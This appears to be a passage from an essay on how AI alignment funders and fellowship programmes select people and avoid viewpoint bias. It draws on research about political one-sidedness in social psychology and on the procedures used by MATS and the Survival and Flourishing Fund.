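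If each funder wrongly approves such a project 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* independent funders backs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance that all *n* funders reject a good applicant, again assuming that each rejects her 40% of the time.

| Independent funders | All reject a good applicant | Someone backs a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
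| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |
| 15 | Almost 0% | 54% |

Adding a second funder brings most of the benefit. Suppose the harmful projects that apply could together do as much damage as the good ones could do good. A third funder would then be worth adding, because it cuts 9.6 percentage points from the risk that a good project goes unfunded and adds 4.5 to the risk that a harmful one gets funded. A fourth wouldn't be, because it cuts only 3.8 points from the first risk and adds 4.3 to the second. The best number of funders depends on invented figures, but the pattern supports a handful of large funders over one or dozens. Those who want more competition accept this, and expect fewer than fifteen serious rivals to Coefficient anyway.

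They also reply that a lone funder can back a harmful project with nobody to dissuade it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight. Having more funders wouldn't have stopped that grant unless the others had some influence over it, so this reply is strongest when funders share what they know.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to some extent to the group's judgment. For ordinary research grants, this would bring back the correlated errors that independent assessment was supposed to prevent. Funders could limit their deference by consulting one another about whether a project is dangerous but not whether it is promising. SFF's advisory panel does something like this, giving opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely harms and benefits are in dispute. Lightcone Commons, by contrast,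 has chosen to give funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants.

Researchers' worldviews affect what they consider dangerous, so a panel like SFF's could still be biased. But most applications from junior researchers are for small projects that couldn't do much damage. The curse is a good reason for caution about a $100 million project on AI capabilities, but a weak reason to make a newcomer with an unusual interpretability idea depend on a single funder.

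### Too few people to judge

A more practical objection is that a new funder needs evaluators, and there are few to hire. Muehlhauser writes that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves that money unspent for another year. Coefficient often fills fewer posts than it planned. A rival that hired away five of its grantmakers might add little capacity, and would probably make worse decisions at first. Two funders can also accidentally fund the same project, and they spend time trying to avoid this.

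Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, questioned this account in the comments. SFF hires people who know the community, gives them a month or two, and distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if that works. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient's staff spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders, which takes far longer than assessing incoming applications. He also suspected that evaluators with more time and context might have decided some of SFF's grants differently.

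Both could be right, because they describe different jobs. Starting a large organisation may need scarce full-time staff, while part-time evaluators can read applications from individuals. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 evaluator for SFF found the process slow and unpleasant, but thought its decisions probably achieved over half of what a better system could have achieved with the same money. Losing up to half the value per dollar is a serious loss for a funder choosing between $50 million projects, but it may be acceptable for small grants if the part-time evaluators find good people whom everyone else has missed.

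To find applicants whom existing evaluators overlook, new funders need a different kind of evaluator. To show that Coefficient hires people straight out of university, Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined his team early in their careers. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. New funders could recruit more widely, for example from the many aid professionals who have recently lost their jobs. These recruits would bring grantmaking experience and fewer loyalties within alignment, but they would need technical advice to tell a sound experiment from a hopeless one. If they all asked the same few senior researchers, they would repeat those researchers' mistakes.

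## What debates about one-sided academic fields show

Even a fair evaluator may miss a mistake that nearly everyone in her field makes. Academics have argued about this problem in social psychology for decades because most social psychologists are on the political left. Political opinions differ from opinions about alignment, but the argument has produced surveys, experiments and models that alignment researchers lack.

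### The case for political diversity

Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) argue in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* that social psychology would produce better research with more conservatives, libertarians and moderates. The six authors include one liberal, one centrist, two libertarians and no conservatives. The journal published 33 commentaries on the paper.

The first premise is that the field is politically uniform. In the 1920s, American psychology professors were about as likely to report voting Republican as Democrat, but by 2006 Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked about 1,000 people at a 2011 conference to raise their hands if they were conservative, three did. Nearly all the commentators accepted this premise, according to *Political diversity in social psychology* (Crawford, 2015),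 which gives the authors' side of the exchange. Two commentators, Hilbig and Moshagen, objected that American Democrats are moderates by world standards.

The field is less uniform than those three hands suggest. *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (Inbar and Lammers, 2012) reports an anonymous survey of 508 respondents. Only 4% called themselves conservative on social issues, but 18% did on economic issues and 10% on foreign policy. Respondents thought their colleagues were further left on economics and foreign policy than the colleagues reported being.

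The second premise is that uniformity can distort research. Duarte and colleagues describe three ways:

- Researchers can build their values into a measure. One study of "denial of environmental realities" counted people as deniers partly for agreeing that the Earth has plenty of natural resources if we learn how to develop them. That is an opinion, and people can hold it without denying any fact. A survey that recorded doubts about rapid AI progress as "denial of AI risk" would have the same fault.
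- They can avoid certain questions. Psychologists called stereotypes inaccurate for decades before Clark McCauley, one of the field's few conservatives, helped start rigorous tests of whether they were.
- They can misdescribe people they disagree with. In an earlier study, conservatives favoured mandatory Christian over mandatory Muslim school prayer, while liberals opposed both, which made liberals look more consistent. When Crawford made the prayer voluntary, liberals favoured the Muslim version.

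No commentator denied that this could happen in principle, though Alice Eagly thought the authors had misrepresented the field's work on stereotypes. Duarte and colleagues limit the claim to politically charged topics and say that most studies of even those topics may be sound.

The third premise, that more diversity would improve the research, drew most of the criticism. Gelman and Gross had seen no evidence that politically mixed fields generally produce better work. Pfister and Böhm denied that opposite biases cancel out. Ditto and colleagues doubted that more conservatives would help the field reach the truth faster, but thought they might broaden the range of questions it studies. Shweder worried that giving researchers' political identities an official role could make things worse.

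The authors replied that nobody demands such evidence before supporting gender diversity. This may expose a double standard, but it doesn't show that political diversity works. Their better argument rests on the finding that people look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike. Two reviewers with opposing views will each find mistakes that the other would miss, even if their biases aren't equally strong.

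The fourth premise is that hostility and discrimination cause part of the imbalance. The case for diversity could hold without this premise, because a field that became one-sided without hostility or discrimination would have the same blind spots. But if the imbalance exists only because conservatives prefer other careers, it doesn't show that anyone treated them unfairly.

### What psychologists said they would do

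For a second survey, Inbar and Lammers again invited everyone on the mailing list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), and 292 people, about 15% of those invited, took part. They asked whether respondents would judge a paper or grant application more negatively if it seemed to them to take a "politically conservative perspective", and whether they would be reluctant to invite a colleague known to be quite conservative to a symposium. They also asked whether respondents choosing between two equally qualified job candidates would be inclined to vote for the more liberal one. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("very much").

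| Decision | Average answer | Answered 4 or higher | Gave 4 or higher for colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 2.4 | 19% | 34% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 2.5 | 24% | 37% |
| Inviting a speaker | 2.1 | 14% | 30% |
| Hiring | 2.9 | 38% | 44% |

Duarte and colleagues report that 82% of liberals admitted some prejudice in hiring. That figure counts everyone who chose 2 or higher on the response scale, so it includes people who reported only a mild inclination, not a settled policy. The question also covered only choices between equally good candidates, though such ties are common in a very selective programme.

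Some respondents may dislike politics of any kind in research, and Inbar and Lammers didn't ask how respondents would treat a liberal perspective. But respondents who were more liberal reported more willingness to discriminate (the correlation was 0.44 for hiring), and a general dislike of politics wouldn't explain that. Liberals were also less likely to think that conservatives faced a hostile climate. Only 17 conservatives answered the question about their own experience of hostility, so their answers are weak evidence of how common it is.

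### What reviewers did

People may discriminate more or less than they say, so experiments on real judgments are better evidence than self-reports. Duarte and colleagues describe one by Abramowitz and colleagues (1975), who asked psychologists to review a manuscript that found left-wing student activists either mentally healthier or less healthy than other students, depending on the version. More liberal reviewers rated the version with healthier activists as more publishable and its statistics as more adequate, although both versions had the same statistics. Less liberal reviewers showed no such preference, but none of them was identifiably conservative.

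Ceci and colleagues (1985) sent proposals to 150 ethics boards that review research on people. The boards approved fewer proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals to study discrimination against minorities. In a more recent experiment by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

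Fosse and colleagues (2011) found no discrimination when they emailed the directors of graduate studies at 75 leading departments in five subjects, posing as prospective students who had worked for either Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign. The McCain volunteers got replies as quick and friendly as the Obama volunteers did. Duarte and colleagues point out that the directors weren't anonymous and probably had standard replies ready, and that none of the departments was in psychology.

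So there is reasonable evidence that reviewers mark down work whose conclusions they dislike, much as Mahoney's behaviourists did. None of these experiments tested hiring, where psychologists admitted being most willing to discriminate.

### Whether the results suffered

A biased review does no lasting damage if another journal accepts the paper, so researchers have also looked for bias in what the field produces.

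*Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* (Viganola, Eitan and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of abstracts from ten years of Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) conferences. Online raters picked out 306 abstracts about politics. Another 2,560 raters judged how much each abstract focused on explaining liberals or conservatives and how favourably it described them. The abstracts focused on explaining conservatives more than liberals, by 0.21 standard deviations, and described conservatives more negatively, by 0.33. Liberal and conservative raters both saw these differences. Researchers who had forecast the results got the direction right but expected larger differences, of 0.41 and 0.45.

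A negative description may be accurate, so the slant doesn't prove that the research was wrong. Viganola and colleagues found no link between an abstract's slant and whether the work was later published or how prominent the journal was. But they knew what had happened to only 137 of the 306 projects, and people who expect rejection may never submit an abstract.

Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, tested whether findings that favour one political side are less likely to replicate. They took 194 psychology articles that other teams had tried to replicate, and had doctoral students and members of the public rate each abstract's political slant. Liberal findings replicated about as well as conservative ones. They found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less well.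 The team, which included Crawford, disagreed beforehand about what they would find, and registered their analysis in advance.

Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), in *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, object that few of the articles were political. From the published percentages, they infer that the students classified about 20 as left-leaning and four as right-leaning, while the public classified six and four, respectively. If two of four right-leaning findings had replicated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. One supposedly liberal finding was that reading literary fiction helps people understand what others are thinking. Honeycutt and Jussim still believe the project's conclusion is probably right, because so many other things affect whether a study replicates. Jussim, who co-wrote the 2015 article, had turned down an invitation to join the project.

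In the Scientific American article *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, Reinero and Jay Van Bavel credit peer review with protecting results from political bias, since reviewers usually work separately and without pressure from a leader. Working separately keeps reviewers from persuading one another, but it doesn't help if they all started with the same assumption. Replication has a similar limit, because the "denial" questionnaire could give the same results every time and still not measure denial.

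In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for bias during data analysis, using an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Beforehand, the researchers said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams reported more favourable effects of immigration than anti-immigration teams, mostly because they chose different statistical models. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates.

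However, the difference was less than half as large without the adjustments (0.033 against 0.085), and the experiment had few anti-immigration teams. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau also co-wrote, had concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results. A critical reply, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, calls the new analysis faulty and argues that it could be read as showing no detectable bias. The experiment makes it plausible that researchers' opinions affect their choice of methods, but doesn't establish by how much.

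### How a field becomes one-sided

Discrimination, self-selection and persuasion by evidence could each produce the same imbalance. Duarte and colleagues put the ratio of liberals to conservatives at 10.5 to 1 in psychology and about 1 to 2 in the United States as a whole, so a liberal is roughly 21 times as likely as a conservative to end up in the field. If committees halved conservatives' chances at each of three stages, such as graduate school, a first job and tenure, that would account for a factor of eight and leave a factor of 2.6 unexplained. So even severe discrimination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although expecting it may keep people from applying.

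Self-selection starts before any committee judges applicants. Liberals enter college more interested than conservatives in doing a doctorate, and they score higher on openness to experience, a trait common among people who pursue careers like research. Once a field has a reputation for being liberal, conservatives may expect to feel out of place there. Duarte and colleagues accept that self-selection explains part of the imbalance and could in theory explain all of it.

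Researchers may also have changed their minds because of what they learned. SPSP's *Social psychology and human values* points out that 41% of Americans in a 2015 survey believed that humans and dinosaurs had lived at the same time. Anthropologists disagree, and nobody calls this bias. Social scientists might similarly know something about the causes of poverty that the public doesn't. This explanation works best for factual questions that the field studies and less well for abortion, since no psychology experiment can settle whether abortion is wrong. Duarte and colleagues cite long-term studies in which students moved towards the politics of their fellow students, whether liberal or conservative, which suggests that education itself had little effect.

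It is more plausible in alignment that evidence has persuaded people, because many of the disputes are about facts. If people who study AI become more worried about it as they learn more, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But people who were already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and they then spend their time with others who are worried. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's views before they entered the field and compare those who stayed with those who left.

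### Two models of useful disagreement

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled how a community can settle on the wrong answer even if everyone in it is unbiased. In his model, published in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), researchers choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each works on whichever method currently seems better, sees some of the others' results and updates by Bayes' rule. If early results make the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

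In a simplified version, three researchers are each 55% confident that a new method beats an old one, and they are right. Each runs one experiment, which points the right way 60% of the time, and drops the method if her confidence falls below 50%. If they share their results at once, two disappointing experiments are enough to make all three drop it, and the chance of this is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

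If the new method is better and each researcher sees only her own result, all three drop it with a probability of 0.4³, or about 6%. Anyone who continues can later persuade the others to return to it. The drawback is that researchers waste more effort on bad methods. If the new method is worse, all three drop it 65% of the time when they share results, but only 22% of the time when they don't.

Zollman uses stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right.

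Disagreement helps in Zollman's model only if it eventually ends. If researchers both hold extreme opinions and see few of one another's results, some stick with the worse method for far too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are nearly equal and the experiments are small. Many alignment problems are hard in this way. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success, and alignment researchers often don't.

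Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a different case for diversity, with a theorem about people who take turns improving a solution. Suppose four designs are worth 0, 5, 8 and 10. Ann can turn the 0 or the 5 into the 8 but can't improve the 8. Bob can only turn the 8 into the 10. Starting from a random design, Ann reaches 8.5 on average and Bob 6.25. Two people with Ann's skills still average 8.5, while Ann and Bob together always reach 10.

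Hong and Page assume that nobody can always find the best solution alone, that somebody can improve any solution except the best one, and that one type of person performs best on average. They draw people at random from a population in which each type can appear more than once. In a large enough pool, the best performers are then nearly all of the same type, so they get stuck on the same solutions. A random group, if it is big enough, almost certainly includes someone who can improve a solution where the others are stuck.

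The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem needed a correction and was trivial once corrected. The random group wins because it is large enough to contain everyone it needs, including the best performer, while the "able" group consists of copies of one person. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a real choice between ten excellent researchers and ten varied ones. Thompson also attributed the success of diverse groups in Hong and Page's simulations to randomness. Daniel Singer (2019) replied with further simulations in which diversity itself explained the advantage.

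For alignment, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone recognises an improvement. Hong and Page's researchers have different skills but agree about what they want, so Ann accepts that Bob's design is worth 10. If she thought it was worth 3 because it relies on interpretability, she would change it back.

### After a star's death

Outsiders may hold back even when nobody rejects them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The study compared their fields with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published over 8% more. The outsiders' additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

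Because such deaths are mostly unrelated to how promising a field is, this is good evidence that a star's presence keeps some people out. It doesn't show that the stars treated anyone unfairly. Few of them controlled journals or grant committees when they died, so the outsiders had probably stayed away for other reasons. They may have expected their work to be unwelcome, or thought the star had already taken the best problems.

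### How far AI safety is like social psychology

Psychology became more uniform over several decades. AI safety is much younger, and many people joined because they were already worried about AI, so the field may never have had balanced views. With so few results, a young field can easily settle on an approach too early, as in Zollman's model. But it can also change course quickly, as when Nanda's team gave up its most ambitious interpretability goals within a few years.

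A concern for safety also partly defines the field. Cancer researchers agree that cancer is worth curing, and nobody proposes to balance them with people who disagree. The shortage of AI safety researchers who think AI is harmless is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. But unlike the wish to cure cancer, the belief that advanced AI may be dangerous is partly a forecast, and it could be wrong. If everyone who designs a test for dangerous behaviour expects to find it, they may not notice when the test counts harmless mistakes as dangerous. The "denial" questionnaire similarly contained assumptions that its designers didn't notice.

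On most other questions, AI safety is less one-sided than social psychology. Conservative psychologists often hide their politics, while alignment researchers publish long criticisms of one another's agendas under their own names. Someone who doubts interpretability can find senior people who agree, but this protects him only if one of them assesses his application. One funder provides more than half the money, so he has fewer places to apply than a psychologist, who can try hundreds of universities. People who disagree about agendas may also share an unexamined assumption, such as one about how quickly AI will improve.

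Alignment also has well-informed critics outside the field, including AI ethics researchers, who mostly publish in a separate network, and sceptical machine-learning professors. Because these critics have their own jobs and conferences, they can keep working on ideas that safety researchers have dropped, which is what Zollman's community needs. But safety researchers benefit only if they read this work and take it seriously. The critics probably seldom help choose alignment fellows, so they can improve the field's ideas without doing much for an applicant who agrees with them.

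## Evaluation procedures meant to reduce viewpoint bias

Alignment organisations have to choose people before anyone can settle the field's disputes, but they can change who judges applicants, what the judges see and how ratings determine who gets a place. Averaging several evaluators' ratings reduces noise and dilutes a bias that only one of them has, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

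| Procedure | Noise | One evaluator's bias | Bias shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen for range | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces, if members really differ |
| S-process | Little effect | Confines it to her share of the money | Helps if one recommender dissents |
| Regranting, golden tickets | Increases | Lets applicants get round it | Helps if one person dissents |
| Structured interview | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect |
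| Hiding names | Little effect | Reduces favouritism | Reduces prestige bias |
| Hiding results or predictions | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces |
| Rating before discussion | Keeps errors separate | Stops it spreading | No effect |
| Partial lottery | Replaces some of it with open chance | Slightly reduces | Slightly reduces |
| AI judges | Reduce | Reduce | May spread it |
| Scoring evaluators later | Detects | Detects | Detects only if the outcome is neutral |

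### Panels chosen for range

MATS uses what it calls a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. MATS staff oversee each stage. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80 fellows. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, aiming for a range of perspectives and subfields. The 12 who were available came from research nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

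MATS advisers rated prospective mentors out of 10 and recommended how many fellows each should have. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because the advisers might be biased. In neglected areas, staff paid special attention to specialists' ratings. MATS used the advisers' recommendations, along with past fellows' feedback on returning mentors, to help decide how many fellows each mentor got.

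The band between 5 and 7 is the best protection against a bias that panelists share, because an agenda they undervalue can still get a mentor. But it works only if staff can tell which agendas the panel undervalues.

The panel as a whole also holds a wider range of views than the raters of any one applicant. The median applicant had four raters, and most advisers concentrated on their own fields. This keeps the close experts whose knowledge Li warned against losing, but four believers in interpretability could end up rating the same interpretability researcher. Such raters may not have been generous, because MATS accepted relatively few interpretability applicants and relatively many who worked on evaluations or oversight. Outsiders can't tell whether that reflects the applicants' quality or the advisers' opinions. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private to encourage candour. Critics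 replied that a list of the advisers' employers and interests gave them little to check, and MATS later named some advisers.

A formula in Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, shows how much range can matter. If each reviewer's scores have a correlation of *v* with true quality, and an average correlation of *r* with other reviewers' scores, the average score of a very large panel has a correlation with quality of

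v / √r

If each reviewer's scores have a correlation of *v* with actual quality and *r* with each other reviewer's scores, the average score of *n* reviewers has a correlation of v√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r) with actual quality. If *v* is 0.4 and the reviewers think differently, with an *r* of 0.25, four of them reach 0.60. If they think alike and *r* is 0.64, four reach 0.47, and even an unlimited number reach only 0.50. Recruiting more people from the same school therefore helps less than recruiting a few from different ones, provided the newcomers are equally good judges. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Batchelor and Dua's study of economic forecasts, in which averages across different schools of thought were more accurate than averages across economists with similar backgrounds. Alignment forecasts are harder to check, so it is less clear that outsiders to a research agenda would judge it equally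 well.

MATS has since also changed how it selects fellows. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each stream reviewed its own applicants for two cohorts. MATS added some central review for the next cohort, and by summer 2026 a central review decided who could apply to streams at all. This limits the influence of any one mentor's opinion early on, but it holds every applicant to the same central standard.

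In the partly centralised cohort, 40% of fellows received an average score of 8 or more from their mentors, compared with 22% to 33% in the previous three cohorts. MATS sees no clear jump in quality, since the average score rose only from 7.16 to 7.52. The scores come from the mentors who chose the fellows, so they can't show whether the new system rejects fewer good dissenters. MATS has not yet evaluated the fully centralised cohort.

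### Funding without consensus

A panel that averages its ratings favours proposals nobody dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead divides its money between evaluators through its S-process (short for "simulation process"). For each applicant, each evaluator (or "recommender") draws a marginal value function, which shows how much good another dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar and the point at which more money becomes worthless. The funder draws similar functions for the recommenders, to show how much money it would trust each one to allocate. An algorithm then allocates money on behalf of each recommender in turn. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their functions until the last meeting ends.

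Suppose two recommenders each control $50,000. They value the first dollar to three projects as shown below, and the value falls linearly to zero at $100,000. Each also accounts for what the other has given.

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the two values are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 9 | 2 | $43,000 | $31,000 |
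| Behavioural testing | 2 | 9 | $43,000 | $31,000 |
| A compromise | 6 | 6 | $14,000 | $37,000 |

A funder that backed only the project with the highest average value would give all $100,000 to the compromise project, whereas the S-process gives most of the money to the projects that somebody finds exciting.

The fund also runs a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everyone's functions and so supports projects with broad appeal. In 2025 it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 that FAR.AI received. Other grants depended on a few people. Of the 88 grants that year, 33 drew on recommenders from only one of the three tracks, and nine drew on all three. The Freedom Track's recommenders gave $1,002,000 to PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, and the Main Track's gave it $12,000. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a recommender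 has less reason to fund a project that somebody else is already funding.

A varied panel doesn't guarantee varied grants, because the funders still decide which recommenders to trust. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a Main Track with six recommenders and $10–20 million, plus Freedom and Fairness Tracks that would each have three recommenders and $2–4 million. According to Manifund, the final recommendations were $31.2 million from the Freedom Track, $13.5 million from the Main Track, $8.0 million from the Fairness Track and $10.4 million from the synthetic mean. Three of the twelve recommenders therefore directed about half the money.

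The 2026 round also ran into trouble. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the process, wrote in September that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended, and said it didn't want to support work that would inflame public debate about AI or people who spread messages advocating violence. In October the fund withdrew another recommendation over the recipient's public statements. Such rules may be reasonable, but they give the organisers an extra veto that applicants can't avoid by finding a sympathetic recommender.

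*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, supports the basic idea but describes value functions that misrepresented the opinions of the recommenders who set them. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after a colleague objected. A recommender from the same round, who thought this remark might be about him, said the figures made more sense in context. Some recommenders also seemed to leave the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. The organisers had promised about 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. There were roughly 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before, though recommenders had to form opinions on only 50.

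The S-process gives unpopular agendas a way to get funded, but people using it must express their judgment as curves, which they may not know how to draw. Nobody has tested it against an ordinary panel, so the case for it rests on its design and its users' experience.

### When one supporter is enough

Regranting is a simpler procedure, in which a donor gives several people a budget each and lets them fund whatever they like. On Manifund, regrantors decide independently and can fund a project within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators work similarly, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators recommend organisations that never applied, including ones that don't know the platform exists.

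A golden ticket lets each reviewer on a panel fund one proposal regardless of what the others think. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used a version of this in a programme for unconventional research, where reviewers don't know who the applicants are.

Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of backing an unusual project. If the project needs a majority, its chance of funding is 0.9%. If each reviewer has a ticket that can fund a project without the others' support, its chance is 41%. As with independent funders, this also helps bad projects. A project that each reviewer has a 2% chance of mistakenly backing would be funded 10% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% under majority rule. Limiting reviewers to one ticket each makes them save it for a project they strongly believe in. Carson and colleagues found that novel ideas seldom get consistently high ratings,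 which is a reason to expect tickets to help but not evidence that the projects they fund turn out well.

Neither method helps if all the reviewers share a view. A reviewer can also use a ticket on a friend, so organisers can forbid tickets for former students and co-authors. They should also consider who pays the evaluators. Lightcone's evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, which rewards careful work but also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like.

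### Interviews that test reasoning

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions in the same order, and the interviewer scores each answer against a written scale. Under this system, Rivera's banker couldn't have skipped the numerical questions for a candidate he liked. In a 2022 review of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. By the formula used earlier for fit, the higher-scoring of two candidates would be the better performer about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones. These figures come from ordinary jobs, where employers know what good performance looks like.

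The scoring scale can still contain the interviewers' worldview. If it gives full marks to someone who "explains why advanced AI will probably deceive its developers", every interviewer will apply the same bias. It would be fairer to give full marks to someone who names an observation that would change their mind. Writing and testing such scales takes staff time, and a fixed list of questions leaves interviewers less room to follow up an unexpected idea.

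Interviewers can also ask candidates to argue for a view they reject, well enough that its supporters would accept the argument as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. An organiser could mix a sceptic's 200-word case for interpretability with cases written by supporters, and ask other supporters to pick out the sceptic's. If they can't, the sceptic at least understands the case for interpretability.

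Candidates who agree with the evaluator should take the same test, since someone who has merely absorbed a mentor's opinions may do badly at it. The test measures understanding without requiring agreement, but a good mimic could pass it and still choose poor problems. Candidates would have to take the test live, because a language model could write a take-home answer. The test also takes up the believers' time, and it has no track record yet in choosing alignment researchers.

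### Hiding names, results and predictions

In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker argue that reviewers should see only information that is good evidence for the question they have to answer. An author's fame usually isn't good evidence about whether a method is sound. In an experiment they cite, Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper but varied the author information they saw. Of the reviewers who saw a little-known author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw a Nobel laureate's name.

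Removing names from proposals is easy, although reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote one. It also does little about viewpoint bias, because the applicant's views are in the text. Ballantyne and Celniker give the example of an old-fashioned reviewer who dislikes new statistical methods. To judge a study, he needs to know which methods it used, but that knowledge biases him.

Hiding the conclusion from reviewers at first is more useful. In tiered review, reviewers assess a study's methods and see the results only after they have submitted that assessment. With a registered report, a journal accepts or rejects a study before the researchers collect data. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses,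 so the format may not account for the whole gap. But reviewers can't reject a study because they dislike its results, as Mahoney's behaviourists did, if they haven't seen them.

Most fellowship applicants have no results yet, so an organiser could hide their predictions from reviewers instead of their results. If the form has separate boxes for the method and the prediction, reviewers can score a set of experiments on probes before they know whether the applicant expects probes to work. This wouldn't work for a philosophical proposal in which the argument is the method, and it can't hide the applicant's choice of problem.

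Reviewers can also score premises and execution separately, as in the five-part breakdown. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, note that common frameworks for judging proposals leave the funder's own values implicit, and scoring a project's chance of success separately from its value would make the funder's values explicit. Separate scores make the form longer, and a halo effect could still raise all of them.

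### Rating first and talking later

Discussion can correct mistakes, for example when one reviewer knows that an experiment has already failed elsewhere, but it can also make a panel's errors more alike. In the first of the two competitions that Lane and colleagues studied, 277 reviewers scored 47 proposals, and most then saw invented scores from "other reviewers". Teplitskiy and colleagues report that reviewers who saw these scores changed their own 47% of the time. Reviewers in the control group could revise their scores but saw no others, and none of them made a change.

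In an experiment where reviewers of proposals saw other reviewers' scores, they were about equally likely to change their own whether the scores were attributed to people in their discipline or a different one. Women revised their scores about 12 percentage points more often than men, and researchers with higher citation records revised theirs less often. These differences remained after adjusting for reviewers' confidence, expertise and other characteristics. If senior reviewers tend to hold one view of alignment, a panel that shares its scores may drift towards that view even if the senior reviewers have no better evidence. The experiment didn't measure the proposals' true quality, so it can't show who should have changed their mind.

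Nearly all the changes were of a single point. The rankings before and after were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89, but turnover was high among the top proposals, which were competing for awards.

These reviewers exchanged only numbers and might have responded differently to arguments, though in TASTE's paired discussions, talking didn't raise agreement with the opposing pair overall. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to submit their ratings first and then share written reasons without the scores. Organisers should keep both the original and revised ratings so that they can see who changed their ratings and why. This requires little more than a delay between the two steps.

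### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications, sometimes fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported in 2020 that 63% thought the lottery was acceptable and 25% didn't. Support was higher among applicants who had won, and most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

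A lottery stops evaluators' preferences from deciding close cases, but evaluators still decide who enters the draw. The table covers a programme that accepts 5% of its applicants, and a good dissenter who would have a 5% chance of getting in if nobody marked him down for his views. The small penalty for dissent is 0.22 standard deviations, as in Javdani and Chang's experiment, and the large one is 0.8, as in Mahoney's. The last column gives the average quality of the people chosen, in standard deviations above the average applicant, if ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with quality.

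| Who enters the draw | Chance with small penalty | Chance with large penalty | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the top 5% get places) | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.83 |
| Top 15% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.62 |
| Top half | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.32 |

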